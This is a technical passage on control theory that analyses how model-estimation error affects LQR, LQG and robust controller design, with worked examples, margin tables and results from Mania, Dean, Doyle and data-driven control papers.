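Plants with many states have no such simple formula, but the estimation error similarly affects the Riccati solution, then the gain, and finally the closed loop. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) bounds the error at each stage. The paper assumes that $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are each within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in spectral norm, that $Q$ and $R$ are positive definite, and that the costs are scaled so that the smallest eigenvalue of $R$ is at least 1. Let $K$ be the optimal gain for the true plant and $L = A + BK$ its closed-loop matrix, with $\|L^t\| \le \tau\gamma^t$ as before.

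The Riccati solution for the estimated model is $\hat P = P + X$, where $X$ is the unknown change. Substituting this into the Riccati equation gives an equation for $X$ whose main linear part is the Lyapunov operator $X - L^\top X L$. Inverting this operator for a right-hand side $Y$ gives the sum $\sum_j (L^\top)^j\, Y L^j$, which is at most $\tau^2/(1-\gamma^2)$ times as large as $Y$. The same model error can therefore change $P$ more when the optimal loop decays more slowly. The remaining terms are small when $X$ and $\varepsilon$ are small, so a fixed-point argument gives $\|\hat P - P\| \le c\,\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ below some threshold.

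Both $c$ and the threshold must depend on the plant. Mania and colleagues show this by comparing a plant that has $A = 1$ and a very small $B = b$ with a model that has $A = 1$ and $B = 0$. If $q = r = 1$ and $b = 0.01$, the plant's $P$ is about 100. The model differs from the plant by only 0.01, but it is not stabilisable, so its Riccati equation has no stabilising solution. Weak actuators are a problem even when the solution exists. For two independent states that each grow by 1% per step, with inputs of strength 1 and $b$ respectively, the general bound on the change in $P$ grows like $\varepsilon/b^4$. A second bound, which requires the plant to be controllable, improves this to $\varepsilon/b^3$.

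**The gain.** For each state $x$, the input $Kx$ minimises today's effort plus the future cost of the next state. Small changes in $A$, $B$ and $P$ change the slope of this function slightly. Because $R$ gives the function a minimum curvature, its lowest point cannot move far. If $f$ bounds both the model error and the change in $P$, the result is

$$\|\hat K - K\| \le 7\,\Gamma^3 f, \qquad \Gamma = 1 + \max\{\|A\|, \|B\|, \|P\|, \|K\|\}.$$

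**The closed loop.** On the true plant, the new gain gives $A + B\hat K = L + B(\hat K - K)$. For any matrix $E$,

$$\|(L + E)^t\| \le \tau\,(\gamma + \tau\|E\|)^t,$$

so the plant is certainly stable if $\tau\,\|B\|\,\|\hat K - K\| < 1 - \gamma$. (The corresponding condition in Mania's paper omits $\|B\|$, but Vignola and colleagues include it.)

The factor $\tau$ matters because eigenvalues can be extremely sensitive to small changes in a matrix. The matrix from the first section, with 0.9 twice on the diagonal and 10 in the upper right corner, has both eigenvalues at 0.9. Changing the zero in the lower left corner to 0.001 moves them to 0.8 and 1. An engineer who looked only at the spectral radius of the original matrix would overestimate how much model error the system can tolerate.

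These bounds are very cautious. For the one-state plant with $a = 1.1$, $q = 1$ and a known $b$, they guarantee stability for errors in $a$ of up to about 0.001, while the direct calculation above allowed an underestimate of 0.9. I would read the theorem as a proof that a safe radius exists and a guide to what shrinks it, but not as a way to compute that radius for a real machine.

### Squared cost, linear cost

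Once the gain stabilises the plant, it costs surprisingly little. For any stabilising gain $\hat K$, the excess average cost is exactly

$$J(\hat K) - J(K) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\hat\Sigma\,(\hat K - K)^\top (R + B^\top P B)(\hat K - K)\right),$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of the state under $\hat K$. The error in the gain appears squared because $K$ sits at the minimum of the cost, where the slope is zero. Combining this with the bounds above, Mania and colleagues prove that a plant with $m$ inputs, and at least as many states, satisfies

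$$J(\hat K) - J(K) \le 200\,\sigma^2\, m\,\Gamma^9\,\frac{\tau^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,f^2,$$

as long as the right-hand side is below $\sigma^2$. For small errors $f$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the excess cost scales as $\varepsilon^2$. The constant depends on the number of inputs, on the sizes of the matrices and on how fast the optimal loop decays. When they write out $f$ for controllable plants, the constant also includes the ratio between the largest and smallest cost weights and a measure of how easily the inputs move the state.

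In the one-state example with $a = 1.1$ and $q = 1$, designing the controller for $a = 1.2$ raises the average cost by 1.4%. Designing it for $a = 1.15$ halves the error in $a$ and raises the cost by 0.35%, a quarter as much.

Robust design, which looks for a gain that stabilises every plausible plant, has a different trade-off. The robust method of Dean and colleagues has a guaranteed excess cost proportional to $\varepsilon$, so its bound is worse when the model is very good. But its guarantee holds for errors up to

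$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{5\,(1+\|K\|)\,\Psi},$$

where $\Psi$ is the largest value of $\|(zI - L)^{-1}\|$ on the unit circle, a measure of how strongly the optimal loop can amplify a disturbance. For the one-state plant with $q = 1$ this limit is about 0.07, some sixty times what the certainty-equivalent guarantee allows. These are limits on what the proofs cover, and the gains themselves may tolerate more.

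Experiments show the same pattern. In a simulation described in the next section, nominal gains failed to stabilise the plant about one time in five. But in experiments by Dean and colleagues, nominal design did better when the model was accurate. Of the two robust procedures they tried, the one that guaranteed only stability did better than the one that guaranteed performance when the errors were small. Mania and colleagues explain that this happens because the stability constraint no longer restricts the choice of gain when the model is good enough, so the procedure returns the certainty-equivalent gain.

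Since the model error falls as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ experiments, a hundred times more data reduces the bound on excess cost by a factor of 100 for certainty equivalence and by a factor of 10 for the robust method. The squared rate also improves the regret of controllers that keep learning while they run, which is discussed later. With little data, though, the first concern is whether the controller stabilizes the plant, and the squared rate doesn't help with that.

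### When the input is free

The proof above uses the curvature of $R$, so it does not cover minimum variance control, where $R = 0$. In November 2026 Vignola and colleagues extended it to costs that leave some or all inputs unpenalised. They replace the curvature of $R$ with that of $R + B^\top P B$, which is positive definite if every unpenalised input direction affects the state. They prove that if the model error is small enough, the certainty-equivalent gain exists, stabilises the true plant and has an excess cost of at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$.

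For any estimated model within the stated radius, the proof uses a fixed-point argument to construct a positive definite solution $\hat P$ of the Riccati equation close to $P$. If $Q$ is positive definite, the existence of $\hat P$ implies that the estimated model is stabilisable and that $\hat P$ is the stabilising solution. The proof therefore doesn't need to assume stabilisability, which an estimated model can lack, as the model with $B = 0$ shows.

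They also replace two of the unknown constants with computable ones. If $\alpha_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ and $\nu$ is any upper bound on the optimal average cost, valid choices are

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{\alpha_0\sigma^2}}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\alpha_0\sigma^2}{2\nu}} .$$

The average cost of any existing stabilising controller can serve as $\nu$, since the optimal cost is no higher. The resulting $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are somewhat loose. For the one-state plant with $q = 1$, even setting $\nu$ to the exact optimal cost gives $\tau = 1.33$ and $\gamma = 0.85$, while the true values are 1 and 0.40.

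Some model errors are also harmless when the input is not penalized. For a one-state plant with $R = 0$, the optimal gain is $-a/b$, so errors that preserve this ratio do not change the gain. If the plant has $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, estimates twice as large, 2.2 and 2, still give the correct gain of −1.1. With $Q = R = 1$, the same estimates give −0.98, while the optimal gain is −0.70.

### Gain and phase margins

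All the bounds so far allow any model error below a certain size. Older results allow much larger errors, but only at the plant's input. These results are strongest in continuous time, where the plant obeys $\dot x = Ax + Bu$.

Take a single input, cut the loop there and inject a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The complex number $\ell(j\omega) = -K(j\omega I - A)^{-1}B$ describes the amplitude and phase of the signal that comes back, with the sign chosen so that the loop is on the border of stability when $\ell = -1$ at some frequency. Plotting $\ell$ over all frequencies gives the Nyquist curve. For an LQR gain, the Riccati equation implies

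$$|1 + \ell(j\omega)| \ge 1 \quad\text{for every } \omega,$$

so the curve never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1. The lecture page *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives two margins from this picture:

- Gain margin: suppose the actuator delivers $k$ times the commanded input. This multiplies $\ell$ by $k$, so the loop reaches the border when $\ell = -1/k$. For every $k$ above 1/2 the point $-1/k$ lies inside the circle, where the curve never goes. The loop therefore stays stable for any $k$ from 1/2 to infinity.
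- Phase margin: a point at distance 1 from the origin and at least 1 from −1 is at least 60° away from −1, as seen from the origin. The loop can therefore absorb up to 60° of extra lag. If the loop gain has size 1 only at 10 radians per second, this is a delay of about a tenth of a second.

If there are several inputs and $R$ is diagonal, each channel has these margins separately. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) covers this case.

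Flight-control engineers still rely on this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) adds a disturbance observer to an LQR controller for an aircraft and shows that the input margins stay the same at every design point. On the sensor side, however, the observer puts an upper limit of 32 decibels, a factor of about 40, on the gain of the yaw-rate measurement.

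An infinite gain margin protects only against errors in the strength of the input. Suppose the model is $\dot x = 0.1x + u$. The low-effort LQR gain is −0.2, which has the guaranteed gain and phase margins. If the true coefficient of $x$ is 0.21 instead of 0.1, the closed loop is $\dot x = 0.01x$, and the state diverges.

### Smaller margins in discrete time

A digital controller holds its input constant between samples, so it cannot correct an error until the next one. This costs some margin. For a single input, the discrete Riccati equation implies only

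$$|1 + \ell| \ge \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{R}{R + B^\top P B}},$$

on the unit circle. This guarantees stability for input factors $k$ between $1/(1+\alpha)$ and $1/(1-\alpha)$, and for extra lag of up to $2\arcsin(\alpha/2)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, these become the continuous-time margins. Shaked (1986), in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, derived margins for the general case from the singular values of the regulator's matrices.

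For the one-state plant with a state cost near zero, $\alpha = 1/a$ and the margins are exact:

| Growth per step $a$ | Lowest stable $k$ | Highest stable $k$ | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.50 | 101 | 59° |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 11 | 54° |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 29° |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 6° |

The growth per step depends on the sampling rate. If deviations double every 0.1 seconds, sampling ten times a second gives $a = 2$ and an upper limit of 2 on $k$. Sampling a hundred times a second gives $a = 1.07$ and an upper limit of about 15. Faster sampling is therefore an easy way to increase the margin, if the sensors and the computer allow it. For plants with no eigenvalues outside the unit circle, *Disc margins of the discrete-time LQR and its application to consensus problem* (2012) proves that low gains can also make a combined gain and phase margin arbitrarily large.

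Several fast unstable modes on one input are much harder. The failed design in *Kernel Methods for Linear Discrete-Time Equations* is a case of this. Its plant has eigenvalues −20, 1 and 20 and a single input, so the determinant of $A$ is −400. The determinant of a closed loop is the product of its eigenvalues, which must be below 1 in size for stability. With a single input multiplied by $k$, it is

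$$\det(A + kBK) = -400\,(1 + k\,KA^{-1}B).$$

For the loop to be stable, $k\,KA^{-1}B$ must lie within 0.0025 of −1. If a gain stabilizes the loop at $k = 1$, changing the input's strength by slightly more than 0.5% will always make the loop unstable. This is true of every linear state feedback gain, whether or not it comes from a Riccati equation.

The paper's estimates, made from noise-free data, were off by about 1% in the largest entry of $A$ and 2% in the largest entry of $B$. With the resulting gain, the model's closed-loop eigenvalues had magnitudes of at most 0.2, but two of the plant's had magnitude 2.1. No choice of cost matrices can give this design a comfortable stability margin. The plant needs faster sampling, another actuator or a far better model.

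### When the state has to be estimated

LQR requires knowing the whole state, but sensors often measure only part of it, with noise. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which runs the model alongside the plant and corrects its state estimate using the difference between predicted and measured outputs. The controller then applies the LQR gain to this estimate. The combination, called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, is optimal when the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian.

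One might expect it to inherit LQR's margins. The complete abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none." His counterexample has two states:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The controller receives only $y$. The measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1, the process noise $w$ has intensity $\sigma^2$, and the cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal feedback multiplies the sum of the estimated states by $-f$, with $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$. The filter corrects both estimates with the gain $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma^2}$.

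Now let the actuator deliver $k$ times the commanded input. The closed loop has four states, two for the plant and two for the filter. For stability, the constant term of its characteristic polynomial must be positive:

$$1 + (1-k)\,df > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

We can make $d$ and $f$ as large as we like by increasing $q$ and $\sigma^2$, so the range of stable gains above $k = 1$ can shrink to almost nothing. The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works out the case $d = f = 10{,}000$, where an actuator one part in a million stronger than nominal makes the loop unstable. If the controller had access to the true state, the same feedback gain would keep the loop stable for every $k$ above 0.0002.

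The problem comes from the filter, which predicts the effect of each input using the nominal actuator strength, so a wrong strength corrupts the state estimate that the controller relies on. Doyle also points out that engineers often increased $q$ and $\sigma^2$ hoping to make a design less sensitive, but in this example doing so makes it more sensitive.

The margins are poor even at moderate settings. With $q = \sigma^2 = 1$, the online note *doyle counterexample* reports a stable range for $k$ of 0.92 to 1.06 and a phase margin of 9°. LQR with the true state has a range of 0.47 to infinity and a phase margin of 62°. Designing the filter for a different kind of process noise, assumed to be extremely strong, widens the range to 0.47 to 167 and raises the phase margin to 61°. Such a filter weights the measurements heavily, so it passes more of their noise to the actuator. A simple hand-designed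 PID controller, which acts on the measured error, its integral and its derivative, has a range of 0.33 to infinity and a phase margin of 46° on the same plant.

Certainty equivalence can still work with a filter. Mania and colleagues prove that the excess cost of LQG control also scales as the square of the model error when that error is small enough. (They measure the error after a suitable change of coordinates, because input and output data do not determine the state's coordinates.) This is compatible with Doyle's result because "small enough" depends on the plant and the design. The allowed error shrinks with the eleventh power of a constant that includes the size of the feedback and filter gains, so the proof guarantees little for designs like Doyle's.

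*Learning the Linear Quadratic Regulator from Nonlinear Observations* (Mhammedi, Foster and colleagues, 2020) studies linear plants that the controller observes only through images or similar data. Its method learns a decoder from images to states, fits $A$ and $B$ to the decoded states and computes the certainty-equivalent gain. But the decoder is accurate only on states like those in the training data, and the new controller drives the plant to different ones, so the method retrains the decoder step by step along the new controller's trajectory. The method provably finds a near-optimal policy, although the bound on the data it needs grows by a factor of 64 when the allowed excess cost is halved. The proof also assumes that the plant is stable without control, so it does not address the hardest part of the problem, which is stabilizing an unstable plant.

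### Discounted costs

An unstable loop is possible even with an exact model. As the first section showed, a discounted cost can stay finite while the state diverges, so the optimal policy for it may be unstable. This policy minimises

$$c_0 + \beta\,c_1 + \beta^2 c_2 + \dots,$$

where $c_t$ is again the quadratic cost at step $t$ and the discount factor $\beta$ is below 1. If we define $\tilde x(t) = \beta^{t/2}x(t)$ and scale the input in the same way, the discount disappears from the cost and moves into the dynamics:

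$$\tilde x(t+1) = \sqrt\beta\,A\,\tilde x(t) + \sqrt\beta\,B\,\tilde u(t).$$

The discounted problem is an ordinary LQR problem for a plant that is more stable than the real one. Its Riccati equation guarantees $\sqrt\beta\,\rho(A+BK) < 1$, which allows $A+BK$ to have any spectral radius below $1/\sqrt\beta$.

Here is what this does to the one-state plant with $a = 1.1$, a state cost of 0.01 and an exact model:

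| Discount factor $\beta$ | Gain $K$ | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | −0.226 | 0.874 |
| 0.9 | −0.148 | 0.952 |
| 0.8 | −0.080 | 1.020 |

At a discount factor of $\beta = 0.8$, the optimal policy lets the state diverge. The policy stabilizes this plant only if $\beta > 0.1/(0.11 + q)$, where $q$ is the state cost. A state cost of 0.01 therefore requires a discount factor above 0.83, while with a state cost of 1 the loop is stable at almost any discount factor. Even when the loop is stable, discounting reduces the model error it can tolerate. At $\beta = 0.9$, the true $a$ can exceed the estimate by 0.048 before the loop becomes unstable, compared with 0.126 without discounting.

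On its own, a discount factor of 0.99 guarantees only that the state grows by less than about 0.5% per step. Over 1,000 steps, or ten seconds at 100 steps per second, that allows growth by a factor of 150. The engineer can easily catch this mistake by computing the spectral radius of $\hat A + \hat B\hat K$ without the factor $\sqrt\beta$.

The same algebra can also add margin. With $\beta$ above 1, the cost weights the future more heavily than the present, and the Riccati equation guarantees a spectral radius below $1/\sqrt\beta$ on the model. Setting $\beta = 1.2$ in the low-effort design for $\hat a = 1.1$ changes the gain from −0.191 to −0.342. If the true $a$ is 1.2, the closed-loop coefficient is 0.858 instead of 1.009. The designer still has to guess how large $\beta$ should be, because the calculation doesn't use the error bound from the data.

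## Choosing a gain that works for every plausible model

Robust design involves searching for a single gain that stabilises every plant within the error bound, whereas a certainty-equivalent gain is based on one estimate of the plant.

For the one-state plant $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t)$, simple arithmetic gives the gains that work for every plausible model. If the data imply that $a$ is between 1.0 and 1.2, the closed-loop coefficient $a + K$ has to lie between −1 and 1 for every value in that range. The largest value, 1.2, requires $K < -0.2$, and the smallest, 1.0, requires $K > -2.0$. Any gain between those limits stabilizes the plant for every $a$ in the range. The low-effort gain for the midpoint of the range, −0.191, is just outside the limits.

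Uncertainty about the input's strength narrows the choice of gain. If the input is multiplied by a factor $b$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the gain has to lie between −1.82 and −0.22. No gain works for every plausible model if the range for $a$ is 2 or wider. The same is true if $a$ exceeds 1 and the sign of $b$ is unknown, because feedback that shrinks the state under one sign enlarges it under the other.

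With several states, checking the extreme cases is no longer enough. Suppose two plausible plants, under the same gain, have the closed loops

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5\end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

Two plants can both have spectral radius 0.5 while the plant halfway between them has an eigenvalue of 1.5. Practical methods therefore need a single condition that covers the whole set of plausible models.

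### The small-gain condition

Dean and colleagues get such a condition by treating the model error as an extra disturbance. Write $\Delta_A = \hat A - A$ and $\Delta_B = \hat B - B$ for the errors, and $\hat L = \hat A + \hat B K$ for the model's closed loop. The real plant under the gain $K$ then obeys

$$x(t+1) = \hat L\,x(t) + w(t) - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B K)\,x(t).$$

This is the model's closed loop, driven by the noise and by a second term that depends on the state. That term changes the state, which in turn changes the term. If each trip around this feedback loop shrinks the signal, the total effect stays finite.

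To make this exact, consider how the loop responds to a disturbance at a single frequency, represented by a complex number $z$ on the unit circle. On the model, the state's response to noise is $\Phi_x(z) = (zI - \hat L)^{-1}$. For the real plant,

$$zI - A - BK = (I + \Delta)(zI - \hat L), \qquad \Delta = (\Delta_A + \Delta_B K)(zI - \hat L)^{-1},$$

and inverting both sides gives

$$(zI - A - BK)^{-1} = \Phi_x(z)\,(I + \Delta)^{-1}.$$

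The true response is therefore the model's response times a correction. Let $\|\Delta\|$ be the largest spectral norm of $\Delta(z)$ over the unit circle. If $\|\Delta\| < 1$, which control engineers call the small-gain condition, the series $I - \Delta + \Delta^2 - \dots$ converges to $(I+\Delta)^{-1}$, and the plant is stable whenever the model is.

In the scalar example with $\hat a = 1.1$ and an error of at most 0.1, the largest value of $1/|z - \hat L|$ is $1/(1 - |\hat L|)$. The condition becomes $0.1 < 1 - |1.1 + K|$, which again gives gains between −2.0 and −0.2. For the earlier two-state matrix with 0.9 twice on the diagonal and 10 in the corner, the response peaks at about 1,000, so the condition allows errors up to about 0.001. This agrees with the previous section, where a change of that size moved an eigenvalue to 1.

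The condition is generally conservative. Dean and colleagues point out that their argument uses only the size of the error, not the fact that $\Delta_A$ is linear and the same at every step. The guarantee therefore also covers time-varying errors, and a gain may fail the test solely because of them. Sharper tests exist, but finding the best gain against a fixed, real-valued matrix error is computationally intractable in general.

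Since the engineer knows only the bounds $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ on the two errors, $\|\Delta\|$ itself is unknown. A usable upper limit is

$$\|\Delta\| \le H = \left\| \begin{bmatrix} \dfrac{\varepsilon_A}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\,\Phi_x \\[2mm] \dfrac{\varepsilon_B}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\,\Phi_u \end{bmatrix} \right\|, \qquad \Phi_u = K\Phi_x,$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Everything in $H$ comes from the model and the error bounds, so an engineer can evaluate it for any gain, including a certainty-equivalent one, before switching anything on. If $H < 1$, the gain is safe for every plant within the bounds. If not, the gain may still be fine, but this test cannot show it.

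### Optimising within the condition

Many gains usually pass the test, and the engineer wants a cheap one. The correction factor $(I+\Delta)^{-1}$ has norm at most $1/(1-H)$, so the true average cost $J$ and the cost $\hat J$ predicted by the model satisfy

$$\sqrt{J} \le \frac{\sqrt{\hat J}}{1 - H}.$$

Dean and colleagues minimise the right-hand side. Doing this directly over $K$ is awkward because the response contains the powers $(\hat A + \hat B K)^k$, which are highly nonlinear in $K$. They use a technique called System Level Synthesis, which optimises over the responses themselves. Let $\Phi_x(k)$ and $\Phi_u(k)$ be the effects of a unit disturbance on the state and the input $k$ steps later. Any stabilising linear policy on the model produces responses that obey

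$$\Phi_x(1) = I, \qquad \Phi_x(k+1) = \hat A\,\Phi_x(k) + \hat B\,\Phi_u(k),$$

and any decaying responses that obey these equations come from some stabilising policy, namely $\Phi_u\Phi_x^{-1}$. The equations are linear in the unknowns, while the model cost and $H$ are both convex. The problem becomes

$$\min_{0 \le \gamma < 1}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \min_{\Phi_x,\,\Phi_u}\ \sqrt{\hat J} \qquad\text{subject to the equations above and } H \le \gamma.$$

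The outer problem is a search over one number, and the inner problem is convex but has infinitely many unknowns, one pair of matrices for each $k$. One way to make the inner problem finite is to cut the responses off after a fixed number of steps and count whatever remains of the disturbance against the limit $\gamma$. The resulting policy's input depends on past states as well as the current one. The number of steps needed grows only logarithmically as the model error shrinks.

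The other way is to insist on a constant gain. Let $X$ be a positive definite matrix and $Z = KX$. Dean and colleagues then solve, for each $\gamma$,

$$\min\ \frac{\mathrm{tr}(Q\,C_{11}) + \mathrm{tr}(R\,C_{22})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix} X & X & Z^\top \\ X & C_{11} & C_{12} \\ Z & C_{21} & C_{22} \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad
\begin{bmatrix} X - I & \hat A X + \hat B Z & 0 & 0 \\ (\hat A X + \hat B Z)^\top & X & \varepsilon_A X & \varepsilon_B Z^\top \\ 0 & \varepsilon_A X & \alpha\gamma^2 I & 0 \\ 0 & \varepsilon_B Z & 0 & (1-\alpha)\gamma^2 I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

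These constraints are linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), meaning that each requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. Minimising a linear function under LMIs is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves reliably. The solution gives the gain $K = ZX^{-1}$.

When both error bounds are zero, the large inequality reduces to $X \succeq \hat L X \hat L^\top + I$, so $X$ is an upper bound on the state's covariance under unit noise. Positive values of $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ make the inequality harder to satisfy. An exact treatment would use one matrix to calculate the cost and another to prove robustness, but that problem is not convex. Using the same $X$ for both makes it convex, but the resulting gain has a slightly higher cost. Control engineers call this a common Lyapunov relaxation.

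### How much the guarantee costs

Let $K$ now be the optimal gain for the true plant, and let $\Psi$ be the peak of $\|(zI - A - BK)^{-1}\|$ on the unit circle, as in the previous section. Dean and colleagues prove that their robust policy satisfies

$$\frac{\sqrt{J} - \sqrt{J_\star}}{\sqrt{J_\star}} \le 5\,(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B\|K\|)\,\Psi,$$

where $J_\star$ is the optimal cost, as long as the product $(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B\|K\|)\Psi$ is at most 1/5. (They call $\sqrt J$ the cost, so at the edge of this range the average cost itself could be four times the optimum.)

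The proof relies on the unknown optimal gain satisfying the constraints of the robust problem when the errors are small. The robust problem's solution therefore has a guaranteed cost no higher than the optimal gain's guaranteed cost, which is close to $J_\star$.

Increasing the penalty on inputs has two opposite effects on this bound. The optimal gain gets smaller, so errors in $B$ matter less, but the loop responds more slowly and $\Psi$ rises.

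The scalar example shows how much performance we give up in practice for the guarantee. It uses $\hat a = 1.1$, an error of up to 0.1 and a state cost near zero. The table gives the average cost, in units of $\sigma^2$, for four designs and three possible true plants.

| Design | Gain $K$ | $a = 1.0$ | $a = 1.1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.191 | 0.11 | 0.21 | infinite |
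| Robust, $\gamma$ fixed at 0.999 | −0.200 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 200 |
| Robust, $\gamma$ optimised | −0.457 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| True worst-case optimum | −0.367 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Fixing $\gamma$ just below 1 amounts to minimising the model's cost among gains that provably stabilise every plausible plant. If the estimate is right, this adds almost nothing to the cost. If $a$ is 1.2, the loop is barely stable, with a coefficient of 0.9999. Optimising $\gamma$ keeps the cost moderate across the range, but it overshoots the true worst-case optimum because it minimises an upper bound on the worst cost.

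### An experiment with three racks

Dean and colleagues tested the method in simulation on their three-state plant from the section on collecting data. Each diagonal entry of $A$ is 1.01, the entries next to the diagonal are 0.01, and the other two entries are zero. The matrix $B$ is the identity, and the cost uses $Q = 0.001\,I$ and $R = I$.

In *Coarse-ID Control*, Recht describes the same plant as a toy data centre. The states are the temperatures of three server racks, each rack warms its neighbours slightly, and each input cools one rack. Penalising inputs a thousand times more than temperatures represents an operator who wants a low electricity bill.

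Each experiment, or rollout, again ran for six steps from rest. The researchers fitted $A$ and $B$ to all the data, bounded the errors with 2,000 bootstrap simulations, and computed the gains. They repeated this procedure 100 times for each number of rollouts. They compared certainty-equivalent LQR with two robust versions, one with responses cut off after 32 steps and the other with a constant gain. They tested each robust version with both the true errors and the bootstrap bounds, which were typically about twice as large.

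After 60 rollouts, the certainty-equivalent gain stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it did, its control cost was often lower than that of the robust designs. But solving the Riccati equation produced a normal-looking gain every time, so the calculation gave no sign of which gains would fail to stabilise the plant.

If the data are too poor for any policy to satisfy the robust constraints, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, and the engineer knows to collect more data before switching on the controller. If the solver finds a policy, that policy stabilises the true plant, provided that the true errors lie within the bounds.

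This safety did not worsen performance much in the experiment. Using the bootstrap bounds instead of the true errors raised the control cost only modestly, as did restricting the policy to a constant gain. With few rollouts, the more complex policy with memory had no real advantage, and responses longer than 32 steps did not improve the results further. Recht reports that his laptop solved problems of this size in well under a second.

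The choice of $\gamma$ made the largest difference. Fixing it at 0.999 gave policies that performed nearly ten times better than those with an optimised $\gamma$. The scalar table suggests this is because the fixed value lowers the cost when the true plant is close to the estimate, and typical errors are about half the size of the bootstrap bounds. It also suggests that the same choice could lead to a very high cost for a plant near the edge of the bounds. Dean and colleagues have no proof of how the cost with a fixed $\gamma$ depends on the amount of data.

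Recht also reports results for model-free reinforcement learning methods on this plant. Even with ten times as much data, they performed far worse than the model-based designs.

### Why the nominal gain fails so often

In a single rack isolated from its neighbours, the temperature deviation grows by 1% per step without control. Because cooling is expensive, the optimal gain is only about −0.042, so under control the deviation shrinks to about 0.968 of its previous value each step. The stability margin is therefore about 0.032, and the rack overheats if the true growth factor exceeds the modelled 1.01 by more than that.

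Recht explains that least squares may well fit a diagonal entry below 1, which makes the rack seem to cool down by itself, and that the controller then hardly cools it because the objective penalizes inputs so heavily. For example, an estimate of 0.95 gives a gain of −0.009, and the true rack continues to heat up by 0.1% per step.

A single rack would rarely fail with 60 rollouts, because the estimate has to fall below about 0.957 and its standard error is about 0.023. Coupling the racks makes failure more likely. When all three warm together, the deviation grows by 2.4% per step, and the loop becomes unstable if this growth factor is estimated below 0.992. That takes an error of about 0.032, or 1.4 standard errors. If everything else were estimated perfectly, this would cause a failure about 8% of the time. Errors in the other entries raise that rate, so a failure rate of one in five is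 not surprising.

The theory is cautious here. For this plant, $\Psi$ is about 32, so the proof of the cost bound applies only when the error in $A$ is below roughly 0.006. Reaching that accuracy would take thousands of rollouts, but the robust calculation gave useful policies with far fewer.

The example is also deliberately hard, with slow instabilities and a heavy penalty on the inputs. With $Q = R = I$, the same plant would remain stable under much larger model errors. Recht remarks that nominal control seems to work quite well in industry.

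### Designing straight from the recorded data

The robust method above summarises the data as two estimates and two error bounds. This loses some information, because the bounds describe balls rather than ellipsoids. Another family of methods works directly with the recorded data.

Put the recorded states side by side in a matrix $X_0 = [x(0), \dots, x(T-1)]$, the inputs in $U_0$, and the states one step later in $X_1$. If there is no noise, then $X_1 = AX_0 + BU_0$. De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, use this to write any closed loop as a weighted combination of recorded steps. Suppose the rows of $U_0$ and $X_0$ are all linearly independent, which requires sufficiently varied inputs. For any gain $K$ there is then a matrix of weights $F$ with

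$$U_0F = K, \qquad X_0F = I, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A + BK = X_1F.$$

An engineer can thus compute the closed-loop eigenvalues of a gain that has never run on the plant, without estimating $A$ or $B$. To find a gain, De Persis and Tesi look for a matrix $Y$ that satisfies

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_0Y & X_1Y \\ (X_1Y)^\top & X_0Y \end{bmatrix} \succ 0, \qquad\text{and set}\qquad K = U_0Y\,(X_0Y)^{-1}.$$

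The inequality is the Lyapunov condition for the closed loop $X_1F$, written in terms of data. With noise-free data, it gives every stabilising gain and no others. They applied it to an unstable chemical reactor model with four states and two inputs, sampled every 0.1 seconds. Fifteen samples, one more than the minimum their condition on the inputs requires, were enough to compute a stabilising gain.

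This formula fails when the data are noisy. The data then satisfy $X_1 = AX_0 + BU_0 + W$, where $W$ contains the unknown noise, so $X_1F = A + BK + WF$. With enough samples, one can choose weights $F$ for which $WF$ cancels the true dynamics. The section on collecting data gave four noisy steps from the plant with $a = 1.1$. With the weights −10.7, −5.2, 0 and 5.5, those data appear to show that the gain $K = 0$ brings the state to zero in one step, but with no control the state actually grows by 10% per step. With other weights, the data would appear to show the same for any other gain. De Persis and Tesi therefore treat noisy data with a separate theorem.

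### Every system that fits the data

van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, assume that the noise is bounded but otherwise arbitrary. In the simplest version, the engineer knows a matrix $\Phi$ with $WW^\top \preceq \Phi$, which limits the total energy of the noise over the recording. A pair $(A, B)$ is then consistent with the data exactly when the noise it implies respects this limit:

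$$(X_1 - AX_0 - BU_0)(X_1 - AX_0 - BU_0)^\top \preceq \Phi.$$

The true plant is in this set, but the data don't show which member it is. A gain is therefore guaranteed to stabilise the true plant only if it stabilises every member.

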